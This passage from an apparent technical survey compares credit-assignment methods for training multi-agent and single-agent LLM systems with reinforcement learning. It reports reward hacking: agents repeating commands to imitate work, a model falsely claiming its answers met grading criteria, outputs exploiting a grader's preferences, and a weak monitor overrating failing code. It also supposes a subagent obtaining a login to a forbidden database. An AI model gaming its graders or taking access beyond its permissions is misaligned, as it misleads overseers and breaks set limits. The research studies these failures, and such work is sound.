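However, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the shift is the same for every alternative at one decision point, so the quoted report still ranks first and the misread date last. If the trainer compares only these alternatives and subtracts their average, the shift disappears. This reasoning applies to the Thinker, whose four messages all respond to the same problem, but not to SHARP's workers, because the planner may give them different assignments in each of the eight runs.

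The shift also matters when a trainer compares different agents. If the orchestrator already knows Alder's date, an average report on Alder gets zero, the same as the vague report on Birch. But a developer deciding whether to keep an agent on the team may want what deletion measures.

### Exact shares without replays

Some tasks allow a trainer to calculate true Shapley values without rerunning any agent. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four or eight agents to find contradictory statements in a shared collection of documents. The team's result consists of all its members' claims, so the trainer scores a subset by pooling and grading the claims of the agents in it. Eight agents form 256 subsets, but scoring them requires no new text from the model. Chen and colleagues' objection doesn't apply because no later agent reads an altered context.

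If two agents report the same contradiction, they split the credit. A false claim lowers the score of the subsets that contain the agent who made it, which reduces that agent's share. Pooling finished claims misses the help that agents gave each other along the way, so He and colleagues pass half of each agent's positive share to the teammates whose messages it cited. A quarter of each agent's reward comes from the team's overall score.

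The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B after 40 training steps. Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real.

| Training | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Shared reward | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

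The shared reward led agents to report more pairs, many of them wrong, and roughly halved precision. Shapley credit raised precision in both teams, although with eight agents F1 was only 0.6 points higher than without training. The method could penalise false claims because they remained in the final result and lowered its score. If another agent had filtered them out first and the trainer had scored only the filtered list, the agents that made them would not have been penalised.

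### Credit for successes and blame for failures

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, proposed treating successful and failed runs differently. After a success, the trainer estimates each agent's Shapley value by replaying the run with different subsets of agents. Each replay follows the original trace until the first turn of a missing agent, and the remaining agents then write new messages. A judge model labels each message +1 if it fits the direction of its author's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it is neutral. If agent $i$ has Shapley value $\phi_i$ and its message at step $t$ has the label $s_{i,t}$, the message gets

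$$r_{i,t} = s_{i,t}\,\frac{|s_{i,t}|}{\sum_u |s_{i,u}|}\,\phi_i,$$

where the sum covers all of the agent's messages.

An agent's message rewards don't add up to $\phi_i$ when the labels have mixed signs, although Yang and colleagues state that they always do. With labels of +1, +1 and −1, the three messages get $\phi_i/3$, $\phi_i/3$ and $-\phi_i/3$, which add up to $\phi_i/3$.

After a failure, the Shapley values must add up to zero, which Yang and colleagues argue would make it unclear who was responsible. The trainer instead uses binary search to find the first harmful message, with a judge that checks whether the run was still on track at a given point. It then trains the model to prefer a better message over the harmful one. Later messages that try to repair the damage can still earn credit. The search is fast, but it can miss the first error if the team recovered from one mistake before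 making another.

Yang and colleagues published the proposal without experiments, which they left for later work. Its treatment of failures depends on finding the first error, and the best methods tested on Who&When found it in only about half of runs.

Neither part of the scheme would penalize a masked fault. If A reports 1982 and the team uses B's date, the run succeeds, so the trainer never looks for a first error. A's Shapley value is zero, and the reward for each of A's messages is a multiple of that value, so A's report would get zero reward even if the judge gave it the worst label.

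### When the orchestrator chooses the team

The Shapley value assumes a fixed set of agents, but an orchestrator can start as many subagents as it likes. If it starts only A and C, each gets 1/2. If it also starts B to look for the same year, A's share falls to 1/6 for exactly the same search. With $k$ agents looking for the year, each gets

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)},$$

which is 1/90 when $k$ is nine. A trainer that compares A's credit across runs would therefore penalise its search whenever the orchestrator also assigned the job to someone else.

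It is also unclear what removing a subagent should mean. If the orchestrator can replace the missing subagent, almost every subagent will look dispensable. If it can't, the trainer is testing an incomplete plan that the orchestrator would never have chosen. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses systems whose set of agents can change. It trains a model to satisfy the properties that define the Shapley value, instead of estimating a separate value for every subset of agents, an approach that has often made training unstable.

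He and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the size of each team. SHARP's planner can vary the number of workers, but masking a worker's report leaves the original plan in place. The resulting credit indicates whether the report was useful once the planner had requested it. To find out whether the request was worthwhile, a trainer would have to compare runs in which the planner made different choices.

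## Crediting the orchestrator's own decisions (COLLATOR and POrchestra)

When a run with subagents succeeds, the orchestrator might have done just as well alone, but the trace contains only the branch it chose. In the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang argues that this missing comparison makes the orchestrator's credit fundamentally harder to work out than a subagent's.

The orchestrator's decision to work alone is just as hard to credit. Zhang found no method for crediting it among the 84 works in the survey. The survey discusses three systems that address the decision to start a subagent. PARL gives a temporary bonus for delegating, AgentSpawn relies on a learned estimate of task complexity, and HALO searches over possible plans. None of them estimates what the same run would have scored if the orchestrator had made the opposite decision.

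### What a replay could settle

A trainer could return to the moment before the decision, as C3 does for messages, then continue the run several times with delegation and several times without. Suppose the team succeeds in 80% of the delegated continuations and 70% of the others. With $n$ continuations of each kind, the typical error in the estimated difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.37}{n}},$$

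which is 0.30 for four of each. It takes 37 of each before the error is as small as the effect of 0.10, and every delegated continuation includes all of the subagents' work.

Even unlimited replays would not show whether one particular success depended on delegation. At these success rates, delegation could turn failure into success in anywhere from 10% to 30% of cases, depending on how often attempts with and without delegation would both fail on the same case. Training needs only the average effect, so this limit matters more to a developer investigating a single run.

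A more serious limit is that a replay measures the value of delegating for the orchestrator as it is now. In the earlier example of serial collapse, the orchestrator succeeds 50% of the time alone and 40% when it delegates, but practice could raise the 40% to 70%. A replay would correctly measure the effect of delegating as −0.10, and training on that figure would cause the collapse. A replay also can't distinguish a bad decision to delegate from a good decision with a badly written assignment.

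### Passing the final reward back to each turn (Uno-Orchestra)

Cui, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Uno-Orchestra*, train an orchestrator that can answer a question directly or divide it into subtasks and choose a model for each. The models that do the subtasks stay fixed. A right answer earns between 0.9 and 1, depending on cost, and a wrong one earns at most 0.1. In a run of $T$ turns with final reward $R$, turn $t$ receives

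$$\tilde{R}_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} R + \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $r_s$ is a small reward for features such as a correctly formatted plan. The trainer then compares this total with those of matching turns in other runs of the same question.

If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the three turns of a successful run get 0.81, 0.9 and 1 times the final reward. Apart from the small formatting rewards, a turn's share depends on its position and not its quality, so a first turn with vague assignments gets the same 0.81 as one with careful assignments if both runs succeed in three turns.

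The matching may also remove the comparison needed to learn whether to delegate. Cui and colleagues match turns by position and by type of action. Suppose four of eight runs delegate in the first turn and three of those succeed, while only one of the four direct answers is right. Plain GRPO would encourage delegation, since it succeeds 75% of the time and direct answers succeed 25% of the time. But if delegations and direct answers count as different types, the trainer compares each turn only with others of its type. The average advantage is then zero for both types, so training doesn't favor either one.

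Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 74.5% with GRPO, 76.0% when runs also branched from shared beginnings, and 77.0% when turn-level credit was added. Adding turn-level credit also cut the cost per question from $0.171 to $0.101. This change introduced the discounted reward and the small extra rewards together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

### Changing one field of the plan (COLLATOR)

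*COLLATOR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does run an alternative to the orchestrator's choice, though for a smaller decision than whether to delegate. The orchestrator writes a complete plan before any agent starts. The plan gives each agent a duty, a model size (small, medium or large) and a list of the earlier agents whose outputs it will read. A program rejects plans that break the format, such as one in which an agent reads a later agent's output.

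The reward for a plan is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{task}} + 1.5\,B - 0.1\,\Omega & \text{if the plan is valid,} \\ r_{\text{invalid}} < 0 & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ measures success on the task. $\Omega$ is a structural cost that grows with the number of agents, the number of links between them and the length of the longest chain. $B$ is a bonus for using few tokens:

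$$B = g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{\tau^+ - C}{\tau^+ - \tau^-}\right)\right).$$

Here $C$ counts the tokens that the agents read and write, with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three model sizes. The bonus is full at or below the lower limit $\tau^-$ and zero at or above the upper limit $\tau^+$. The factor $g$ is 1 for a right answer and $\rho$ for a valid plan that gives a wrong answer, where $0 \le \rho < 1$.

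This partial bonus lets GRPO favour plans that use fewer tokens even when every plan for a question fails. But it could also make a wrong plan score higher than a correct one. If a right answer counts as 1, a correct plan that reaches the upper token limit earns 1 before structural cost, while a wrong plan that uses very few tokens earns 1.5$\rho$, which is more whenever $\rho$ is above 2/3. Uno-Orchestra's reward rules this out, since every right answer earns more than any wrong one. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on the token bonus, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 84.3% to 72.2%.

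To credit a single field, the trainer makes one of three edits: it deletes a link between two agents, replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or moves an agent to the next smaller model. It then executes the edited plan and computes

$$\Delta R = R(\text{original}) - R(\text{edited}).$$

Suppose a plan for the factory question has three agents that report the dates and a fourth that compares them. The plan uses 4,000 weighted tokens, the limits are 2,000 and 6,000, and $\rho$ is 0.2. Its four agents, three links and two chain levels each add 0.1 to $\Omega$, for a total of 0.9. The reward for a right answer is then 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.66. The table shows three possible edits, but the trainer would try only one.

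| Version of the plan | Answer | Weighted tokens | Reward | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | 4,000 | 1.660 | – |
| Comparer doesn't receive the Birch report | Wrong | 3,800 | 0.085 | +1.575 |
| Comparer doesn't receive the Cedar report | Right | 3,800 | 1.745 | −0.085 |
| Comparer uses a small model instead of a medium one | Right | 3,500 | 1.848 | −0.188 |

The trainer ignores differences smaller than 0.01. For the rest, it adds the loss

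$$-\,w \log \operatorname{sigmoid}\bigl(\beta \,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta R)\,[s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{edited}}]\bigr), \qquad w = \frac{\min(|\Delta R|,\, 0.5)}{0.5},$$

where $s$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in the edited field and $\beta$ is a constant. Reducing this loss makes the better version of the field more likely relative to the worse one, and no other part of the plan gets direct credit. The Birch edit has a weight of 1 and the Cedar edit 0.17.

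The Cedar edit succeeds only because Birch happened to be first. On questions where the omitted company was first, the same edit would give a wrong answer, which would count against the edit about six times as much as a success counts for it. If that happens one time in three, training will keep the link. But a link to an agent that only checks for rule violations would never change the answer and would add tokens and structural cost, so training would tend to remove it.

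All three edits make a plan simpler, so they can show whether a link was worth having, but not whether the plan needed another link or a larger model. No edit adds or removes an agent either. In the Cedar example, the Cedar agent still searches, although no other agent reads the result. GRPO compares whole plans with different numbers of agents, but COLLATOR's orchestrator isn't allowed to answer a question itself, so training can't compare delegating with working alone.

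COLLATOR averaged 90.7% on six tests of reasoning and coding, compared with 88.5% for the best fixed team. The ablation is better evidence about credit: adding the single-field credit to GRPO raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU, and by 0.9 and 0.8 points on the maths tests GSM8K and AQuA. AQuA has only 254 questions, so its gain is two more correct answers. The reduction in the agents' token use was clearer, at 15.5%, 10.2% and 31.7% on the three tests.

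The extra executions increased training tokens by 21.6%, even though the trainer reused the outputs of agents that an edit didn't affect. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Doubling the weight on the single-field loss lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, to well below GRPO alone, and increased the agents' token use.

### Learning from subagents' requests (POrchestra)

COLLATOR fixes the plan before work begins, so nothing the agents discover can change it. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces POrchestra, a system in which a subagent can pause and ask the orchestrator for a different task, more information, another tool or more steps. The subagent describes the state of the work and quotes evidence for its request. The orchestrator can change the assignment, and the same subagent then continues with its earlier work still in context.

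In one run, the task was to find the postcode with the lowest property crime rate and save the loft apartments there. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 postcodes, including the lowest, 3.44. It told a subagent to look up the other 12 and compare all 30, but didn't pass on the 18 rates. The subagent found a minimum of 12.17 among its 12 and requested the missing rates because it couldn't compare all 30 without them. The orchestrator supplied them, and the run succeeded.

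A final reward would give the incomplete assignment full credit. The training method, On-Policy Orchestration Distillation (OPOD), can correct it in three steps:

1. A judge reads what the orchestrator knew at the time, the assignment it wrote, and the subagent's later work and requests. The judge is a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the model that the orchestrator started from. If it finds that the assignment caused a problem, it writes a hint, which in this case was to include the earlier crime rates.
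2. A frozen copy of the orchestrator, the teacher, sees the original situation with the hint added.
3. The orchestrator in training sees the situation without the hint and writes a new decision. The trainer moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's.

For a situation $s$ and a hint $h$, the third step reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s, h)\bigr),$$

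a measure of how far the orchestrator's probabilities are from the teacher's. The orchestrator thus learns to act as if it had received the hint. This gives it more information than a low score would, because the hint describes a better assignment.

A subagent's request doesn't automatically count against the orchestrator. Under its instructions, the judge can blame the orchestrator only for failing to make a choice it could reasonably have made with what it knew. If a user changes the task halfway through, the subagent's request for a new goal isn't evidence of an earlier mistake. When the judge is unsure, it must not assign blame.

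A second loss uses the final reward to make every orchestrator decision in a successful run more likely. In the crime-rate run, this loss reinforces the incomplete assignment, while the hint discourages it. Feng and colleagues prove that adding the hints with some positive weight reduces the expected squared error of the update, provided that the bias in the hints is finite and their noise is unrelated to the noise in the reward. But the case for OPOD depends on the experiments, because the proof would also hold for hints that contained no information. Shrinking a noisy estimate slightly towards zero also reduces its squared error.

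### What the 9.1% and 10.0% measure

The paper's headline gains are relative improvements, not percentage points. The 9.1% is the average gain over the strongest alternative for each pairing of three models and three benchmarks. In points, the average gain is 4.6: 8.6 on GAIA2, where agents work in simulated apps and new events can change the task; 4.0 on the research questions of GAIA; and 1.0 on software repairs. The repair test used 100 problems, so one point is one repair. An untrained Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator throughout, so none of these gains involves OPOD. They are evidence for letting subagents ask for changes, not for a method of assigning credit.

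The 10.0% concerns the small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B. It matches the average relative gain of OPOD over the same orchestrator after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example runs. That amounts to 5.5 points on GAIA and 5.4 on GAIA2:

| Training of the small orchestrator | GAIA | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 29.7% |
| Fine-tuning on example runs | 72.4% | 43.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then final reward only | 76.1% | 46.1% |
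| Fine-tuning, then hints only | 75.8% | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then both (OPOD) | 77.9% | 49.2% |

Hints alone worked about as well as the final reward alone, which suggests that the requests contain useful information about the orchestrator's decisions. Adding hints to the final reward gained only 1.8 and 3.1 points, or about three tasks out of 165 and four out of 128. The results also depended on the weight given to the hints. With the worst of the three weights tested, the GAIA2 score was 44.5%, lower than without hints.

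### A subagent that is wrong but never asks

POrchestra works best when a subagent can detect that it is stuck. In one test, Feng and colleagues removed a subagent's access to a tool at a random moment. The agents recovered 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. A missing tool is easy to detect because the next attempt to use it fails. But if the Birch subagent misreads 1962 as 1982, nothing fails, and it reports the wrong date as finished work.

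The judge also examines assignments that led to no request, so it could still find a fault in the trace. For example, the orchestrator might have asked for Birch's first factory and left out the word "abroad". But a subagent that confidently answers the wrong question would appear to be working as intended, and the judge is instructed to assign no blame if the work goes as intended and shows no concrete problem. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the judge misses such faults or blames a sound assignment. If the assignment was clear and the subagent misread the report, OPOD has nothing to correct, because it trains only the orchestrator.

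Subagents' requests also tend to reveal what an assignment lacked. A subagent with three unnecessary tools has little reason to request a change, and one given a pointless task may just finish it. COLLATOR's edits test only whether a simpler plan would have worked, so they miss what a plan lacked. Neither method tests whether the orchestrator needed a subagent at all.

A subagent may also request something it shouldn't have. Suppose the Birch subagent asks for a login to the forbidden database, the orchestrator provides it and the run succeeds. The judge is told to consider what would have improved the assignment, but not whether the subagent should have had the access it requested, so the hint might be to include the login from the start. Feng and colleagues recommend explicit limits on what such requests can authorise, with human oversight of consequential actions. The orchestrator's decision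 would at least be visible, so a permissions check could stop the login before it happened.

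## Grading the intermediate work (BOAD, PRO-STEP and Lean4AgenticRL)

POrchestra's judge looks for flaws in the orchestrator's assignments. Other methods give a grade, called a process reward, to every agent's work or every step. If the Birch subagent misreads 1962 as 1982 and the orchestrator corrects the error, the outcome reward is still 1, but a grader that compares the subagent's report with its source can give the report a 0.

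Some process rewards cannot do this. Some step scorers learn from labels that researchers make by completing a solution several times from a given step and counting the correct answers. Such a scorer estimates the step's effect on the result, as C3 does, so it misses faults that never change the answer. Yang and colleagues point out that other schemes label every step of a correct solution as valid, which in a team would leave redundant messages and free-riding unpenalised.

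### Asking which subagents helped (BOAD)

*BOAD* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an AI judge to choose subagents for a team that repairs software. Each candidate is a prompt for one kind of work, such as finding the faulty file, with a description of how the orchestrator should use it. All the candidates run on the same model, and BOAD searches for a good combination of prompts without changing the model's parameters.

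BOAD scores a candidate subagent by the share of runs in which a judge, Claude 4, decides from the trace that the subagent helped. Scoring it by the success rate of the runs that used it would allow free-riding. Suppose a subagent that only restates the problem always works alongside one that reliably finds the faulty file. If their team repairs 60% of the bugs, both would score 0.6. With the judge, the subagent that restates the problem should earn nothing, while the other earns credit for finding the right file even if a teammate then botches the repair.

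Testing every possible team would cost too much, so BOAD treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In round $t$, it picks the three subagents with the highest values of

$$\hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is a subagent's average score so far and $n$ is the number of rounds in which BOAD has tried it. In round 20, a subagent with an average of 0.7 over ten rounds gets 0.7 + 0.77 = 1.47. One with an average of 0.5 over two rounds gets 0.5 + 1.73 = 2.23, so BOAD tries it first. Each chosen trio works on 12 bugs, and now and then Claude 4 writes a new candidate. After 20 rounds, the two subagents with the highest helpfulness scores form the final team.

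Xu and colleagues tested the result on SWE-bench Live, a set of 300 recent software problems:

| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One agent | 12.3% |
| One agent with an optimised prompt | 16.3% |
| Team with hand-designed subagents | 14.0% |
| Team with two subagents chosen by success rate | 15.3% |
| Team with two subagents chosen by helpfulness | 20.0% |

Teams of three subagents also did better when the subagents were chosen by helpfulness, solving 16.3% of problems against 11.3%. These comparisons favour the judge, but each figure has a sampling error of about two points, and the last two rows differ by 14 problems. Team size mattered as much as the criterion. Teams of one, three, four or five subagents chosen by helpfulness solved between 13.7% and 16.7%.

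A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how a subagent helped. BOAD's judge, like LEAD-RL's, would probably answer yes for a subagent that took a correct year from the forbidden database.

### Training a team on a coach's scores

BOAD uses grades to select subagents. Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, used them to train all three agents in a team. A stronger model, called a coach, scores every action from 0 to 10 after reading the agent's role, its input and the results of its tool calls. In their data-science team, one agent prepares the data, another builds a predictive model and a third writes the predictions. If the third agent can't find a file, the coach can trace the problem to the agent that should have saved it and lower that agent's score instead of the third agent's.

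On a mathematics competition, the larger of the two models tested improved from 49.2% to 66.7%. However, Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each benchmark and compare it with the untrained team, so the result doesn't show whether the coach's scores work better than a shared final reward.

The data-science team succeeded in 12 of 24 test attempts before training, 16 at its best and 14 at the end. The late decline was entirely in classification tasks, where the model predicts a category. The coach had given higher scores to regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. The decline was only two attempts, so it could be chance. But the training formula would allow such an effect, because it compares each action's score with the average for the whole batch, which gives work on regression tasks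 an advantage regardless of its quality. Comparing only runs of the same task, as GRPO does, would cancel a preference for one type of task.

### A trained scorer for search steps (PRO-STEP)

Running a large judge on every step takes a lot of compute, so a trainer can teach a smaller model to imitate it. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, did this for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained a single agent, but its work is much like that of a search subagent in a team.

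The agent first attempted 2,000 questions 16 times each, which produced about 110,000 steps. QwQ-32B, a larger model, labelled each step good or bad and gave a reason. Its instructions make "bad" the default. To be labelled good, a search must be specific and return something relevant, a claim must have support in the retrieved documents, and an answer must follow a successful search. These rules would catch the Alder subagent's guess of 1975 even when the team still answers "Birch, 1962". Steps after an error can still be good, because the agent can recover with a better search. An 8-billion-parameter model then learned to reproduce the labels and reasons.

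To train the agent, Kim and colleagues let it try up to three alternatives at each point in a run, which creates a tree of possible runs. They rank the alternatives by

$$V(s) = \bar{Q}(s) + 0.3\,\hat{r}(s),$$

where $\bar{Q}(s)$ mainly reflects the quality of the answers that followed step $s$, and $\hat{r}(s)$ is the scorer's label, 1 or 0. Training makes the higher-ranked step more likely relative to the lower-ranked one. Suppose a flawed search has a $\bar{Q}$ of 0.7 and a sound one has 0.5. Answers alone would favour the flawed search, but the scorer's label puts the sound one ahead, at 0.8 to 0.7.

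The agent would probably not train on that pair, though. To save compute, Kim and colleagues keep a pair only if the preferred step also led to a clearly better answer. The scorer may therefore help mostly by excluding pairs that would teach the agent to prefer flawed steps, and a sound step and a flawed one that lead to equally good answers would not form a pair. They also trained a version without this filter, which was about as accurate, but they measured flawed steps only in the filtered version.

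PRO-STEP compares its method with a version that built its pairs from answers alone, using the same trees and training settings. Of 1,500 questions, the answer-only version got 447 right and PRO-STEP got 474. The share of correct answers with at least one flawed step before the answer fell from 40.3% to 26.8%, so the number without a flagged step rose from about 267 to 347. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 32.7% to 34.5%.

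The drop in flawed steps is probably real, but its size is uncertain because QwQ-32B applied the same rules to create the training labels and to measure the result. Some of the drop could come from steps that QwQ-32B accepts but that are still flawed. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled about 500 steps, it agreed with QwQ-32B on 91% of answers and 77% of searches but only 56% of pure reasoning steps. Accuracy is measured without these labels, but the gain depends on the scorer's weight. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered average accuracy to 31.4%, below that of the version with no scorer.

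### What a program can check (Lean4AgenticRL)

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) replaced part of the judge's work with mechanical checks. It also trained a single agent, which repairs software and carries out tasks by typing commands. The agent explores the problem and writes a plan in stages, such as reproducing a bug, repairing it and testing the repair. An AI model translates the plan into Lean, the proof-checking language, specifying what must be true before and after each stage. The same model then assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage.

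Lean or ordinary Python code can decide some of these conditions directly from the trace. Programs can also detect empty activity in individual steps:

- running the same command three times in a row;
- issuing commands that do nothing or only wait;
- printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything;
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed.

Other conditions, such as whether the agent found the cause of a bug, require interpretation, so an AI judge decides them. Lean then checks whether the findings together show that a stage is complete. It can express fairly complex requirements, such as that a test run must follow every edit. But Lean guarantees only the logic, so if the AI model mistranslates the plan, puts a step in the wrong stage or misjudges a condition, Lean will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise.

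Each run gets +1 if the final tests pass and −1 if they fail. A completed stage raises the reward of its steps and an incomplete one lowers it, while a step that breaks a mechanical rule gets −1 or less:

| Result of the run | Step in a completed stage | Step in an incomplete stage | Step that breaks a mechanical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Tests fail | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

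The upper right cell shows the penalty for a masked fault, where a pointless repetition gets −1 even though the run succeeded. However, the trainer uses this table only when none of the runs in a group succeed or at least 75% do, because final scores give a less stable signal in those groups. In every other group, each step gets only its run's +1 or −1, so a pointless repetition in a successful run isn't penalised.

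Wang and colleagues trained two models, LAR-9B and LAR-27B, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on TerminalBench, a set of 89 varied command-line tasks:

| Benchmark | 9B before | LAR-9B | 27B before | LAR-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0% | 64.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3% | 32.8% | 64.7% | 68.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1% | 29.5% | 69.6% | 77.3% |

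In shorter training runs with the 9B model, Lean4AgenticRL did better than GRPO trained on final scores alone, on both software repairs and command-line tasks. On software repairs, GRPO improved for 15 training steps but fell back to roughly its starting level by step 20, while Lean4AgenticRL improved throughout and reached 56.0% after 30 steps. But Lean4AgenticRL also changes how the trainer compares steps, by matching those from the same stage in different runs, so its advantage can't be attributed to the mechanical checks alone.

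Stage scores can show progress even when every run fails. The 27B model failed a puzzle about chess at three successive checkpoints, so the outcome reward was −1 each time. Over those checkpoints, the share of stages it completed rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. It solved the puzzle at the fourth checkpoint.

The AI steps around Lean were fairly accurate. Claude Fable 5.1 reviewed 1,200 training runs and found errors in 8.0% of the translated conditions, 6.2% of the stage assignments and 4.8% of the verdicts on whether a stage was complete. Some verdicts were wrong because a long stage didn't fit in the judge's context.

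In the factory example, a program could use the log of tool calls to detect every login to the forbidden database, and it could check that a quoted sentence appears in the annual report. A judge would still have to decide whether "began operations overseas" means the same as "opened a foreign factory".

### How training exploits a grader's mistakes

The main objection to process rewards is that graders make mistakes and training reinforces behavior that exploits those mistakes. Removing the mechanical penalties from Lean4AgenticRL caused this. The AI judge looks for signs of work, such as repeated attempts at a repair, which an agent can imitate by repeatedly running the same test. Without the penalties, the agent repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and scored 49.4% on software repairs instead of 56.0%.

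A model's text can also mislead a judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly wrote that its answers met the grading criteria, even when a required derivation was missing, and the judge could give those answers high scores. To measure how much these claims raised the scores, the researchers regraded the suspect answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each criterion. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that wrote critiques learned to repeat the same ones, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

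The most careful measurement comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained single models to write medical and scientific answers. The reward was the weighted share of listed criteria that an AI grader counted as met. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% at the end. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

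Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the stronger models on 82.9% of the medical criteria. So a grader can be fairly accurate on ordinary answers and much worse on the answers that training selects. This is a concern for PRO-STEP, whose labels agreed with Claude's at a similar rate. But PRO-STEP builds its pairs once, before the agent trains on them, so the agent has far less opportunity to adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

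A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem. The stronger models rejected 15% to 21% of the new medical credits, and the share did not grow. But a more accurate grader could not make up for criteria missing from the list. When judges compared answers without the list, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained with this grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less correct and less concise.

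### Rewarding good work only when the answer is right

A common reply is to keep the final answer in the reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving it out by training a small model only on the scores of a trained step scorer. On competition mathematics, the step scorer gave the model more than 0.9 out of 1, but the model solved fewer than 4% of the problems. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore argues for combining step scores with a reliable check of the answer.

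*HaPRL* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a score for the intermediate work by a score for the final answer. Its agent answers questions about large images by zooming in on parts of them. An AI judge compares the agent's search with the record of a person's search of the same image and gives it a score between 0 and 1. The reward is that score if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

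Suppose two of eight runs are right, one with a search score of 0.9 and the other with 0.3. GRPO gives them advantages of +2.5 and +0.5, and each wrong run gets −0.5. If all eight are right, four with 0.9 and four with 0.3, the careful searches get +1 and the careless ones get −1. An outcome reward would score all eight the same, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. A lucky guess therefore still gets a positive advantage when most runs fail, as it does under FAPO, but it gets a negative one once careful successes are common.

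With outcome-only training, accuracy on the hardest image set rose by 28.6%, but the judged quality of the searches that led to correct answers fell by 8.4%. Across all six sets, search quality barely changed with outcome-only training and rose by 2.8 points out of 100 with HaPRL. HaPRL was also more accurate for all four models tested. Its largest lead, 44.3% against 34.0%, is partly due to a poor baseline, since the same model scored 40.1% without searching before any training.

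*H2R* (2026) tested how strict this condition should be for mathematics. Accuracy was 45.7% when only correct solutions could earn process rewards, 41.3% with a softer version of the rule and 39.1% with no rule. Without the rule, 34.2% of wrong solutions had high process scores. These accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so if the test had only 46 problems, the strict rule led by just two or three.

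In a team, the condition brings back part of the original credit problem. If all three subagents must be right and each is right 80% of the time, a subagent that does its job will still be on a failed team 36% of the time. Multiplying its grade by the team's result would give it zero in those runs, whereas BOAD's judge can still credit it. M-GRPO compromised by adding the two scores, so good work in a failed run earned something. Wang and colleagues also add them, but they limit a stage score's effect on the reward to half the size of the outcome reward. Their mechanical checks can only lower the reward, so an agent can't collect extra reward by satisfying them repeatedly.

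### Grading a team with a weak monitor

In all of these experiments, the final answer had a reliable check or the researchers had a stronger grader to compare with. *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford student project by Park, considers a team whose only grader is weaker than its members. Three 8-billion-parameter agents discussed a programming problem and submitted code. A 3-billion-parameter monitor read both and gave a score between 0 and 1. It never saw the tests, which Park ran separately.

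Almost all of the monitor's mistakes were scores that were too high. Over 1,000 evaluations, it gave a failing program a score of at least 0.5 in 40.5% of cases and a correct program a score below 0.5 in only 1.3%. It praised one team for discussion and peer review even though the team's code failed every test.

Park trained teams with three ways of dividing the monitor's reward. In the counterfactual version, an agent's credit is the monitor's score minus the score after the agent's contribution is replaced with a fresh attempt.

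| Training reward | Monitor's average score | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, monitor's score | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Team, shared score | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Team, monitor grades each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Individual grades did not reduce the exaggeration. The gap between the monitor's ratings and the test results was 0.25 with either individual grades or the shared score, but only 0.03 with counterfactual credit. This is probably because the monitor rewards tidy discussion in almost any version of a message, so the subtraction removes most of that bonus. An agent could still gain from one unusually persuasive message that makes bad code look good.

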